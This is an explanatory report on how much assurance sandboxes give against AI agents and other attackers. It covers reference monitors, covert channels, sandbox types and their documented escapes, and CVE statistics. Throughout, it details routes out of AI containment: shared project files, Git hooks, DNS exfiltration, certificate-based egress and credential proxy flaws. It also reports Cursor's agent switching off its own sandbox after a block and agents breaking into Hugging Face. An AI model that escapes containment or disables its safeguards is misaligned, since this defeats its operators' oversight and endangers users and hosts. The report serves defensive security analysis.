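# How much assurance sandboxing gives against attackers who can find software flaws

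## What is a sandbox, and what has to be true for it to hold?

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running inside it can read, change or contact. Web browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, phones do the same with apps, and cloud companies use sandboxes to separate different customers' programs. AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a command line, now run in sandboxes too. An agent can do harm by mistake or by following instructions planted in a text it reads, and the sandbox should contain that harm. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing as giving each part of the agent explicit limits: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them.

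A sandbox is itself software, and it has bugs like any other software. Code that exploits one may escape, which means gaining access outside the sandbox that the rules should have denied. *Airlock* (2026), a proposal for a hardened sandbox, reports that agents have already escaped from more than one kind of sandbox, through wrong settings as well as bugs.

### One request, from the program to the kernel

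Suppose an agent's code, running in a sandbox on a Linux machine, tries to open a file of passwords. The code can access the disk only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and handles files, memory and network connections for every other program.

To open a file, a program passes the kernel a path (the file's name and location) and a flag for the access it wants: reading, writing or both (Linux manual, *open(2)*). The kernel then works out which file the path refers to, as the manual's *path_resolution(7)* page describes. It starts from the program's root directory, which need not be the real root of the disk, since a sandbox can give a program a private view in which most files have no path. It goes down the path one directory at a time, checking at each step that the program may search that directory, and following any symbolic link (an entry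 that points to another location). At the end it compares the program's identity with the file's permission bits, which set out separately what the file's owner, members of the file's group and everyone else may do. Landlock, a kernel feature documented in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), can add further checks by letting even an unprivileged program limit its own access to files and the network.

If every check passes, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program then uses to read or write the file. If a permission check fails, the kernel returns −1 with an error code for "permission denied", and the program gains no access to the file.

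A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the security rules forbid. The Linux manual describes one classic source of vulnerabilities. A program checks something about a path and then acts on it, but between the two steps, another program redirects a directory in that path, so the first program acts on a different file from the one it checked. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain access. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the people responsible for fixing it don't yet know about it.

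A misconfiguration is different, because the software works as designed but a setting leaves a way through. On a traditional Unix system, the superuser, or root, bypasses all file permission checks. If someone starts the confined program as root and leaves the password file visible to it, the kernel will let the program open the file. File descriptors also stay open by default when one program starts another, so a launcher that fails to close them can pass an open file into the sandbox. File permissions won't stop the confined program from using that file, because the kernel checked them when the file was opened and doesn't check them again.

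Everything that has to work for the refusal to be reliable is called the trusted computing base. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers hardware, firmware and software. For the password file, that means the kernel, the processor features that keep ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory, and whatever tool set up the sandbox. The list is longer for *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal. It includes the host's kernel, a layer that traces system calls, a file-system driver, a network proxy, Tether's own component for interpreting commands, and the compiler and proof checker behind its formal proofs.

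The attack surface is the part of the trusted computing base that code inside the sandbox can reach. It includes the path lookup and every other kernel service the program may call. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a training method for groups of agents, gives its agents a root shell inside the sandbox, where they can rewrite almost any file, including the program that runs their commands. The designers therefore trust nothing inside. They rely on the sandbox's own kernel and on services outside the sandbox, and they keep the reference answers outside too.

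A sandbox has to control access to the network as well as to files. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the boundary with the host machine and the boundary with the network as separate. An egress path is any route, intended or not, by which data can leave, and one can exist even when no file check has failed. In an example from *Sandlock* (2026), another sandbox for agent code, a list of permitted network addresses blocks most destinations, but an attacker's server may share an address with a service the agent legitimately needs.

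### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, gives the standard account of what such a checking mechanism needs. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would write their own programs on it. The panel worried most about a user with legitimate access writing a program to take control of the operating system. An agent with a command line is in much the same position as that user.

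The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. Three requirements go with it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worthless.
- It must be always invoked. Any program that runs with the check switched off becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards.
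- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson checked a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor failed too, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also not tamper-proof, since several attack exercises had succeeded against it. General-purpose kernels today are much larger still, so a sandbox that relies on one fails the size requirement.

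*Kairos* (2026) applies the same requirements to AI agents. It puts the agent, its tools, its memory and the processes it starts inside one boundary, and a monitor at the edge intercepts every outgoing effect and releases only those it approves. The guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the host, the isolation layer and the monitor are correct.

### A program can leak without breaking in

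Even a perfect reference monitor would leave open a problem that Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. When a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data, the program might read only what the customer gave it and still pass that data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is whether the customer can prevent this. It is a nasty problem partly because a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly at least produces wrong answers.

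Some of Lampson's examples are plain, such as writing the data to a file that the owner collects later, but others don't look like communication. Many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. A confined program that may only read can therefore signal one bit by holding a file open or not, and the owner's program can read that bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Even the ordinary file request described earlier can carry messages. A program can also vary how much it loads the machine, while another program measures the slowdown. That channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through as long as the effect on the system is not zero.

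Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds: storage that others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would close them all, but Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical, because even routine operating system services count as calls. He proposed instead to list every channel and block each one or, with less effort, to accept some leakage and bound its rate. He argued that this was feasible, but admitted that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

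The bill is the closer comparison for an agent with network access, because the agent has to send data out to do its work, and that data can carry more information than the task requires.

### Four conditions

For the password file to stay closed, four things have to be true together.

The policy must forbid the right things. If it protects the password file but not a backup copy, the passwords can leak even if everything else works. The configuration must express the policy, which it fails to do when someone starts the program as root. The software must enforce the configuration, without a flaw in the path lookup or elsewhere in the kernel. And the hardware must do what the software relies on, above all keep the program out of kernel memory. ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, lists only correct mechanisms, protection of those mechanisms, and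 correct settings, and assumes the policy is sound.

A sandbox holds only if all four conditions are true, so doubts about each one add up. For example, if each condition had an independent 95% chance of being true (an invented figure), the chance that all four are true would be about 81%.

Designers usually work on some of the conditions and assume the rest, and the careful ones state which they assume. *Sandlock* trusts the kernel and excludes kernel vulnerabilities and side channels (leaks through timing and similar effects). *Tether* offers machine-checked proofs about its policy engine but leaves kernel exploits and sandbox escapes out of scope. Such exclusions are reasonable, provided nobody cites the result as proof that the agent cannot get out. *Airlock* uses processor features to shield its monitor from the host's operating system, so it relies less on the kernel and more on the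 hardware. Anderson assumed working hardware and thought that hardware failures had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. That judgement was fair in 1972 but has been harder to defend since 2018, when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that let programs read memory they should not see.

### Security and assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that the four conditions hold. A sandbox can meet all four and still give little assurance because nobody has examined it. If experts have studied a sandbox for a year, it may give a good deal of assurance even though it contains a flaw they missed.

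Anderson wrote that if a team of authorised attackers fails to break in, the state of the system's security is "unknown", because the result depends so much on who was in the team. Repairing the flaws that a team does find is not much stronger evidence of security. In one case, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made over 250 changes after a successful attack, which took 10 to 15 person-years including testing. A second attack then succeeded in less than one person-week.

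### How much can the attacker spend?

The panel also estimated how much a break-in would cost. These figures are an early example of a search budget, meaning the time, money or computation an attacker can spend looking for a way out.

| State of the system | Cost to the defender | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
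| Parts rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

These are expert guesses in 1972 dollars, and "blocked" is a forecast about a kind of system that nobody had yet built, made in a report written to request money to build it. By these estimates, half a million dollars of repairs raised the attacker's cost by only $5,000. In every row but the last, whether the system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so the question can't be answered without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can do, knows, wants and can spend.

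When a bug makes a program request the wrong file, the kernel refuses, and the program usually does nothing to get around the refusal. Even weak systems can therefore stop some accidents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, judged that the systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attack.

A lone skilled attacker deliberately searches for flaws but has limited time and ideas. This attacker fits the low-effort rows of the table, which cover a month of work or less against a system as delivered and three months or less after repairs.

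A state team can put specialists on each layer, keep them there for years and practise on its own copy of the target. It can also plant a flaw instead of searching for one. Anderson called a planted flaw a trap door. The panel knew of no actual case, but Anderson saw no technical obstacle to planting one, because computer centres installed the manufacturer's updates without question.

Thousands of AI agents working in parallel are a newer kind of attacker. They start inside the sandbox and are limited by the computation available to them, which their operator may be providing for another purpose. They need not have an enemy's aims. *SideKernel* treats the reason for an agent's hostility as immaterial, and mentions a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents inadvertently broke into the company Hugging Face.

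A sandbox that would probably hold against one person may not hold against many AI agents. If each attempt has probability *p* of finding a way out, and *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 10% for a hundred attempts, 63% for a thousand, and more than 99% for five thousand. Real attempts are not independent, though. Copies of one model probably try many of the same things and miss the same flaws, which would lower these figures, while agents that tell each other what they have found would raise them. If the sandbox has no flaw that the agents can reach, *p* is zero and the number of agents makes no difference.

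This is why a list of the attacker's powers is not enough. In *Tether*'s threat model, the adversary can issue any terminal command and knows the whole policy. That description fits both one agent with an hour and a thousand agents with a year, although the thousand agents are more likely to find a flaw in the underlying kernel.

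## What must an attacker break to leave each kind of sandbox?

Sandboxes differ mainly in what stands between the confined code and the host's kernel. In the lightest kinds, the code sends its requests straight to that kernel, and one flaw in how the kernel handles them can be enough for the attacker to escape. Heavier kinds put a second kernel or a simulated computer in between, so the attacker has to find a flaw in that layer or combine several flaws.

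Code sizes for these layers are order-of-magnitude estimates. They give a rough idea of how far a design is from meeting Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the whole checking mechanism. However, confined code never reaches all of a large program, and a line count doesn't measure how carefully people have checked the code.

### Process sandboxes

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary program. On Linux this usually involves seccomp, a filter for system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Linux offers more than 300 of them on a typical PC. Before the untrusted code starts, the launcher gives the kernel a set of rules. The kernel checks every later call against these rules and either allows it, returns an error or kills the program. The program can't remove the rules.

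The filter can check which system call a program makes and the numbers it passes, but it can't read memory that those numbers point to. A program opening a file passes the memory address of the path, so the filter can block all file opening but can't block access to the password file alone. Designers therefore combine it with a mechanism that can restrict access to particular files, such as Landlock.

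The trusted computing base is still the entire kernel. The Linux source has about 40 million lines, most of them for hardware that any given computer lacks. The filter shrinks only the attack surface, and a flaw behind any permitted call can still let the program escape.

The rules can also be incomplete. Google's coding tool Antigravity ran its agent under Seatbelt, Apple's process sandbox for macOS, with a profile that allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the list had missed operating-system features through which the agent could run code outside the sandbox. Seatbelt enforced the profile as written, so the flaw was in the policy. A profile that forbids everything except a list of permitted operations fails more safely, because a forgotten entry breaks a feature and somebody notices.

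### Containers

A container is a bundle of restrictions that one kernel applies to a group of programs. NCC Group, a security consultancy, lists the main ones on Linux. Namespaces give the programs a private view of files, processes and the network. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use. The kernel also takes away some of the superuser's powers and adds access rules that the programs can't change. According to VMware, several containers share a single operating system, while each virtual machine runs its own full or partial one.

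All those containers therefore depend on the same 40 million lines of code. Container software often adds a seccomp filter, but the filter is loose because it has to suit almost any program. The default filter in Docker, the best-known container system, blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to Docker's documentation. The trusted computing base also includes the programs that set up the restrictions: a runtime that starts each container, an engine that accepts users' commands, and often an orchestrator that manages containers across many machines.

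Attackers have found flaws in each of these. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 200 weaknesses across the container stack. The paper's test set has four tasks at the orchestrator level, eight at the runtime and engine level, and six at the kernel level. Many of the runtime tasks need no software flaw. In some, for example, somebody has started the container in "privileged" mode or given it access to the engine's control socket, and whoever controls the engine can usually control the host.

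A runtime flaw from January 2024, CVE-2024-21626, resembles the launcher mistake described earlier. The runtime runc, which Docker uses, left open a file descriptor for a host directory, and a program in the container could use it to reach the host's files. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a flaw in how Docker's engine passes requests to the plug-ins that approve them. A plug-in could check an empty request instead of the real one, which might let an attacker create Docker images with access to stored credentials. Docker's developers had introduced that bug in 2024 while fixing a similar one.

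The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, notes that an attacker who escapes a container may move down into the server, to gain access to all its containers, or up towards the orchestrator.

*PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) quotes Microsoft's position that, among Windows containers, only those isolated by a hypervisor provide a security boundary. Aqua Security, which sells container protection, quotes Google as writing that a container "isn't a strong security boundary". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that a container alone is generally not a strong boundary, and that isolation by a hypervisor is the minimum where one is needed. The NCSC doesn't tell organisations to avoid containers, and in February 2024 it published guidance on how to build and run them securely (LexisNexis, 2024).

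Even so, AI agents often run in containers. Marchand and colleagues observe that large cloud providers typically use stronger isolation, while much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker for speed and compatibility.

### A second kernel in user space

Google's gVisor keeps the convenience of a container but stops the confined program from calling the host's kernel directly. gVisor intercepts each system call the program makes and passes it to the Sentry, which does the work of a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary process. The Sentry manages the program's memory, processes and network connections itself. It calls the host's kernel only when necessary, and a seccomp filter limits it to a few dozen of the host's system calls.

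To escape, an attacker normally has to take over the Sentry and then exploit a second flaw, in the host kernel code that handles one of those few dozen calls. Taking over the Sentry is harder than taking over most kernels because Google wrote gVisor in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. But the Sentry still has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and the host kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

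The second step has sometimes been easier than intended. Until August 2018, the filter around gVisor permitted a system call that an attacker could use to rename files on the host (CVE-2018-16359). The fault was in gVisor's filter, not in the host kernel. Few complete gVisor escapes are publicly recorded, but this is weak evidence of its security because far fewer people have attacked gVisor than Linux.

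### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer. Three things separate this guest system from the host. The processor has a mode that traps sensitive operations. A hypervisor handles those traps and controls which memory the guest can use. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. A program called the virtual machine monitor imitates devices such as disks and network cards.

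Emulated devices have historically been the weak part of virtual machines, and Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor for microVMs, emulates only a handful. In 2020, its designers counted about 50,000 lines of code in it, compared with more than a million in QEMU, the usual monitor for full virtual machines. A determined team could study Firecracker's own code thoroughly, but not its whole trusted computing base, which also includes KVM and the rest of the host's kernel.

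A flaw called PwnEscape showed the difference in October 2026. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found it, with help from an AI model, during a contest in which the cloud company Vercel paid people to attack its sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the sandbox runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and that Vercel counts only the microVM as the boundary.

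The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which processes packets from the guest, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. It was in neither KVM nor Firecracker, although early reports such as Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* called it a KVM zero-day, as Vercel's chief executive had done. The kernel checked a packet's header, later changed the packet on the guest's instructions, and still relied on the earlier check. This is the same kind of mistake as the redirected directory in the Linux manual.

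Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production systems, but that the researchers gained full control only on their own lab machines. For the Firecracker demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, a wrapper that removes most of the monitor's privileges. iTnews points out that production systems aren't meant to run that way. Amazon said its own services weren't affected. The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence against a carefully configured host than the headlines suggest, but the memory leak alone breached the isolation that the microVM was supposed to enforce.

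Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reported that the fix entered the main Linux source on 14 October, though some distributions hadn't yet delivered it. Customers couldn't repair the host from inside a guest, so they had to wait for the host's operator to install a new kernel and restart the machine.

### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine works the same way but imitates a whole computer, including old hardware that few guests use. In 2015 researchers disclosed VENOM, a memory error in QEMU's imitation of a floppy-disk controller. Many operators who had never given a guest a floppy drive were still exposed, because QEMU included the controller by default.

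Old code also caused the Januscape flaw of 2026, in KVM. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found that KVM could keep using memory after releasing it, an error known as use-after-free. The error was in the code that translates the guest's memory addresses into the host's. Modern processors do most of this translation themselves, so ordinary guests never reach that code. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that a guest reaches it through nested virtualization, in which a customer runs one virtual machine inside another. Few people had reviewed the code since 2010.

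According to Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026), the Januscape attack needs root access in the guest, which anyone who rents a cloud machine normally has. It works on Intel and AMD processors but not on ARM. Kim's published demonstration crashes the host, and he says he also has an unreleased version that takes full control. The fix was a single line of code. The flaw did not involve QEMU, so a smaller monitor alone would not have helped. Switching off nested virtualization would have made the faulty code much harder to reach.

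### Browsers

A browser runs untrusted code and confines it in two layers. In Chrome, a web page's code runs in a renderer, a process that can't open files or start programs. The JavaScript engine inside the renderer limits what that code can do. If an attacker breaks the engine and takes over the renderer, an operating-system sandbox still confines the renderer, which must go through a more privileged browser process for almost everything.

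An attacker therefore usually needs one flaw to take over the renderer and another to escape it, either in the operating system's kernel or in the way the browser process handles requests. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported that spies were using a flaw of the latter kind, CVE-2025-2783. Chrome's message-passing system on Windows could give the renderer a reference to something it should not have been able to use. The trusted part of a browser has millions of lines of code, not counting the kernel.

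Coding assistants now contain their own browsers, with looser rules so that the agent can preview a project. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the company Forever Security tested five such products and that each broke one of the usual browser rules. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its project folder but didn't apply the check to background scripts that the page started, so those scripts could read the whole disk. In Anderson's terms, the check was not always invoked. Codex had no such check.

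Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, saying that the user had already agreed to trust the project folder. But Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Codex and VS Code were still unfixed on 29 October 2026.

Cursor's sandbox failed differently. The agent it confined could switch it off, which violates Anderson's first requirement however good the sandbox's code is. In the attack, a page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved the command with one keypress. The sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

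### Separate hardware

The strongest separation comes from running code on a dedicated computer with no network connection. The code can't send requests to any software outside, so the attacker has to rely on what people carry in and out. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers isolated this way on USB drives, using flaws in how Windows handled the drives' contents.

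The trusted computing base of an air-gapped sandbox is mostly firmware, the people who follow the procedure, and the software that reads the drives at the other end. Covert channels such as sound or heat are also possible, but they need a receiver nearby. An air gap also doesn't prevent social engineering (manipulating people), because people read the output. Marchand and colleagues mention earlier work on AI containment that lists social engineering among seven problems to solve.

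Few agents can work in such isolation. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) points out that an agent may need to fetch code, install a package, call an AI model or upload its result.

| Kind | What the confined code can reach | Trusted software, rough size | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | System calls that the filter permits | Host kernel: tens of millions of lines | Incomplete rules in Antigravity's macOS profile, 2026 |
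| Container | Most of the host kernel's calls, sometimes the engine | Host kernel, runtime and engine | File descriptor that runc left open, 2024 |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then a few dozen host calls | Sentry: hundreds of thousands of lines, plus host kernel | Filter that permitted a renaming call, 2018 |
| MicroVM | KVM, a few imitation devices and the host code behind them | Firecracker: about 50,000 lines, plus host kernel with KVM | Host network code (PwnEscape), 2026 |
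| Full virtual machine | KVM and many imitation devices | QEMU: over a million lines, plus host kernel with KVM | Floppy controller (VENOM), 2015; KVM memory code (Januscape), 2026 |
| Browser | JavaScript engine, then requests to the browser process | Browser: millions of lines, plus host kernel | Chrome's message passing on Windows, 2025 |
| Separate hardware | Whatever people carry across | Firmware and the software that reads the media | Stuxnet on USB drives, 2010 |

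Every row except the last includes a general-purpose kernel. Stronger designs put more layers in front of that kernel or expose less of it to the attacker, but their security still depends on it. Systems built on small, formally verified kernels are the main attempt to remove this dependence.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

An attacker may not need any of these flaws. A coding agent has to write files in the project folder. Programs outside the sandbox read the same folder, and some of the files in it determine what those programs run.

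Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security found seven ways past the limits of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Four of the seven depended on files that the agent was allowed to write and that software outside the sandbox later used. In one case, Cursor's agent could replace the Python interpreter stored in the project. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, would later start that interpreter to identify it. Other cases involved settings for Git, which tracks changes to code, and lists of tasks that the editor runs automatically.

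Two more of the seven involved a trusted program or command directly. In one, agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could send requests to Docker's engine, which runs in the background with high privileges and would do what the sandbox forbade the agents to do. In the other, Codex ran certain Git commands without asking because their names sounded harmless, but with the right options those commands could write files or start other programs.

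The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that the researchers never touched the sandboxes themselves, which is right except for the Antigravity profile. Pillar reports that the makers fixed five of the seven problems, and it gives the makers' advisory numbers for three. Google accepted the two problems in Antigravity as valid but downgraded them because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get the user to trust a malicious project. Pillar sells a product that watches for these handovers, so it has a reason to present them as a general pattern, but the fixes are good evidence that the individual flaws were real.

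Approval lists have a related weakness. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on a series of articles by Docker, describes another Cursor flaw that Pillar found. Some commands built into the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) ran without approval and could change settings that a later, approved command would use. The attack worked even when the list of permitted commands was empty. Cursor fixed this flaw in January 2026, and its documentation now describes the list as best-effort.

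A stronger boundary around the agent doesn't stop it from attacking the host through shared files. Docker Sandboxes, a product for coding agents, runs each agent in a microVM with its own kernel, but by default it shares the project folder with the host. Docker's documentation warns that Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) therefore remain active on the host, and that a developer reviewing the changes won't see a tampered hook. Giving the agent a separate copy of the folder helps, but someone still has to decide which changes to accept.

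### Permitted services and network filters

Code can escape through the network in similar ways. Tuttle argues that code which finds one unguarded path to the network has escaped containment, even if the virtual machine works as designed. Vercel has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells network controls, but the argument fits the definition of an escape used here.

Some paths out of a sandbox are there by design. Amazon described one mode of its AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents, as having no network access. The mode still allowed lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. A lookup can carry data out inside the name, and the reply can carry instructions back. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust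 used this to control code in the sandbox from outside. An attacker could steal valuable data this way only if the operator had given the sandbox access to it. Amazon replied that the behaviour was intended and told customers who wanted complete isolation to use a different mode. The attack didn't require breaking any software, and customers who trusted the description were mistaken about what the sandbox allowed.

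Vercel's filter is stricter. It runs on the host, outside the microVM, and covers DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections. For an encrypted connection, it reads the name of the requested server, which the program normally sends unencrypted at the start, and compares both the name and the address with the customer's rules. Checking both helps with the shared-address problem that *Sandlock* described. However, once the filter has approved an ordinary connection, it passes the encrypted contents through without reading them.

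In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced a way around this filter. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), the agent connects only to an approved server, but a specially made digital certificate causes that server to contact a server the attacker controls. The data leaves through the approved server, and the sandbox never contacts the forbidden address. AIR said Vercel needed time to work out a fix, and there was none when the article appeared on 13 October. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so the account comes only from AIR. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

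The difficulty goes beyond certificates, because a filter can check which servers the agent contacts but can't easily check what those servers will do as a result. Any permitted server that fetches, forwards or publishes things on request can become an egress path. GitLab (2026) writes that in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, the agent reached the internet through a flaw in a package proxy that its sandbox was allowed to contact.

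### Credential proxies

An agent often needs a secret key to use a service, but a key inside the sandbox is easy to steal. Vercel and Docker therefore keep keys on the host. The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key before forwarding the request. Code in the sandbox can use the key but can't copy it. This protection depends on the proxy sending the key only to the intended service.

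Docker's proxy previously had a flaw involving agent kits, which are ready-made agent configurations that other people publish. After a developer approved a kit once, a later update to it could send the developer's real key to an attacker. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed the flaw on 30 November 2026 in *CVE-2026-136998*.

IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on one by BleepingComputer, explains that Docker recorded which addresses the developer had approved for the key. This policy was sound, but the proxy didn't enforce it on later runs. It checked only whether the developer had approved the service, for example Anthropic's, and not whether the request was going to an approved address.

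The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, in versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, according to PCQuest. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key, and the published findings don't establish that attackers used it widely. The attack did not break the microVM's isolation. An administrator checking the log afterwards would have seen an ordinary permitted connection and no record that the proxy had added a key to it.

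## How common are exploitable flaws in software?

Software has many defects, fewer vulnerabilities, and fewer still that code inside a particular sandbox could use to escape. People often quote a figure for one of these as though it described another.

A defect is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from how its developers intended. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of roughly 1 to 25 defects per thousand lines of code in delivered software. Most defects have nothing to do with security. For example, a mistake in a keyboard driver might light the wrong lamp. A defect is a vulnerability only if it lets someone do what the security rules forbid.

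An attacker can use a vulnerability to escape a sandbox only if it lies in the attack surface and is powerful enough to get through the boundary. A flaw in the kernel's Bluetooth code is no use on a cloud server without Bluetooth, and a flaw that only crashes the machine doesn't let the attacker read anything outside the sandbox.

### Vulnerability density

Vulnerability density is the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code. The Linux kernel's developers number each kernel vulnerability for the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, the public catalogue of disclosed flaws, and publish their totals. When they reached their 10,000th entry, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, reported that the team had rejected 254, leaving 9,746. The kernel has about 40 million lines of code, so its density is about 244 vulnerabilities per million lines.

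The 9,746 are known flaws, and the developers have fixed nearly all of them, so the figure doesn't measure how many flaws remain in the current kernel. It also depends heavily on what the developers classify as a vulnerability.

### The CVE list

The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 100,928 new CVEs between January and 21 November 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. October 2026 had 17,004, four times as many as October 2025.

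Other counts differ a little, partly because some analysts include rejected entries. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck's count had reached 100,222 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. For 2025, the forecasters at FIRST, an association of incident response teams, counted 49,972, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, writes that nobody in the CVE system checks for duplicates, and that a surprising number of entries describe ordinary stability bugs that cross no security boundary.

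These errors are small compared with the main problem, which is that the count rises when people look harder. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 vulnerabilities in one Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433, and AI tools for finding flaws explain much of the increase there and elsewhere.

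Reporting has also become easier. In 2016, 24 organisations could assign CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) puts the number at 480. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that some of these organisations have been adding old flaws to the catalogue, which inflates the recent totals. It also warns that the count often dips because people were ill or on holiday.

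FIRST's forecasts show how quickly the effort put into finding flaws can change. In February, its median forecast for 2026 was about 59,000 published vulnerabilities. It raised that to about 66,000 in June, and the actual total passed 100,000 in November. The amount of code in the world can't have grown enough in nine months to account for the difference.

Many weaknesses never get a CVE number. The CVE list generally leaves out flaws in a company's private software and in the throwaway programs that AI assistants write. It also leaves out most misconfigurations, because a bad setting on one company's server is not a flaw in a product.

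VulnCheck says that attackers are known to use about 1.4% of CVEs and that this share has stayed steady, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026. The US government's equivalent list had shown no rise by July.

For a sandbox, this figure is too low in some respects, because unnoticed attacks go unrecorded and attackers who already have a working exploit don't need another. It is also too high in that most of these flaws have nothing to do with sandboxes, such as Clubic's example of one in a controller for supermarket refrigerators.

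### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, on which so many sandboxes depend, is the product where the CVE count is hardest to interpret.

The Linux kernel's developers used to avoid CVE numbers, which they thought outsiders often assigned for bad reasons. In February 2024 they took over assigning them. According to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*, the kernel team went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

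The team's rule is deliberately broad. The Linux kernel project's official documentation, *CVEs*, explains that almost any bug at this level of a system might be exploitable, and that people often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it. The team therefore assigns a CVE number to "any bugfix that they identify". *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) says that readers take this phrase too literally. Jones was one of three team members who read and voted on every patch entering the stable releases. A patch got a CVE number if all three voted for it, and a second review and discussion if two did. They gave numbers to 863 of the 16,514 changes between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, about 5%.

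The team normally issues a number only after a fix is available, so the kernel's count consists almost entirely of fixed flaws and can't include zero-days.

Kroah-Hartman's tally sorts the entries by the year of the fix:

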